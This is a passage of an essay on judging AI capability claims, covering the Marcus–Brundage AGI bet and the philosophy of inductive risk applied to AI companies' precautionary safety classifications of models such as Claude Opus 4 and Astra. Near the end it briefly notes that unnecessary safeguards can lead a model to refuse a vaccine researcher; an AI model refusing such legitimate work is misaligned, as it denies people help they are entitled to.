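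The terms deal with several likely disputes. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. They allowed some tailoring of a system to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. They also suggested a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as the judges think it feasible.

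Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs a success on at least one of the three set at the level of a major prize. He and Marcus agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Seven would not be good evidence that a system lacks it, because very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. One reader commented on the announcement that those tasks demand more than he would expect of AGI.

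The wording leaves a lot for the judges to decide. Testing can't confirm that 10,000 lines of code contain no bugs, and critics disagree every year about which screenplays deserve an Oscar. The mathematics task was also vague until it was revised after Daniel Litt raised concerns. The system must now correctly convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. This standard is much clearer but very strict, since a system that converts 95% of papers correctly would have only about a 36% chance of passing.

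The bet still has more than a year to run. At one point, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. AI has improved greatly since the two men made the bet. Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but these are small puzzles built for a benchmark, and the bet requires AI to learn almost any new video game. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably doesn't count as a discovery made with little or no human involvement, because Alpöge worked on it for months.

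Marcus has since argued, with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that success on particular tasks, "even when impressive, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence". So far this is consistent with the bet, because their main complaint is about fixed and often well-known tasks, and much of the bet requires new material. But if AI does eight of the ten tasks, Marcus can't fairly use this argument to dismiss the result, because he accepted in advance that eight would be strong evidence.

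The judges' decision will settle who won the bet, but it won't oblige anyone else to accept their standard for a good screenplay. It will also be weak evidence about who is the better forecaster, because someone who is right to be 91% confident will still lose about one bet in eleven.

A criterion set in advance is useless if no result could meet it. Ho and Berg give a possible example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. One trial measured whether the model improved people's plans for acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement over people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so people using the model would have had to score 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could go above 100%.

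### The cost of being wrong

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid judgements about what matters. Evidence never proves a hypothesis conclusively, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

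Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to earlier stages of research. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, experts who examined the same rat liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours. A researcher who counts the doubtful slides as tumours is more likely to raise a false alarm, and one who counts them as healthy is more likely to miss a danger. AI companies face a similar choice when they decide how hard to try to get dangerous help from a model before calling it safe.

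A simple calculation shows how the cost of a mistake changes the evidence we need. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if a danger turned out to be real. If the probability of the danger is *p*, the precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C*/*L*

If the loss would be 100 times the cost of the precaution, a probability above 1% is enough to justify taking it. So we may have good reason to guard against something we think probably won't happen.

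Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for a researcher who can estimate the probability, though Rudner had already argued that she must still decide whether the evidence for her estimate is good enough. Either way, a company about to release a model can't leave the decision to others.

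In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and other software to carry out tasks. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "High" capability in biology. As a precaution, it still treated the system as having High capability and applied the stronger safeguards for that level.

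Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, calling its stronger protections "precautionary and provisional". Ho and Berg concluded that AI companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, because the tests couldn't rule the danger out. These conclusions are consistent, because a person can doubt that a danger is real and still think it worth guarding against.

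OpenAI used similar language about cybersecurity in August 2026. Before releasing Astra, it said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety rules. It also paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level.

Critics can object that people will mistake a precaution for a finding. "OpenAI classifies ChatGPT agent as High" sounds like a test result. A journalist might later cite the label as proof that the system can help a novice cause an epidemic, even though OpenAI applied it because it was uncertain whether the system could. A company may not mind this confusion, because a dangerous model also sounds like a powerful one. Unnecessary safeguards can also obstruct useful work, for instance when a model refuses to help a vaccine researcher.

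Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but must not take the place of evidence. The damage an epidemic would do is a good reason to add safeguards to a model, but it isn't evidence that the model could help cause one. A company can keep values and evidence separate by publishing its test results, how likely it thinks the danger is, and why it chose its safeguards.

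Saying that a company "cannot rule out" a danger is not enough by itself, because a company that had run no tests could truthfully say it about any model. The statement is informative only if the company ran tests that would probably have ruled out the danger if the model had been harmless. The company should also say what evidence would lead it to relax the precaution. The laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 found no significant benefit for beginners, but it was too small to exclude a doubling of their success rate. Whether that result justifies removing a safeguard depends on how much harm a doubling could do.
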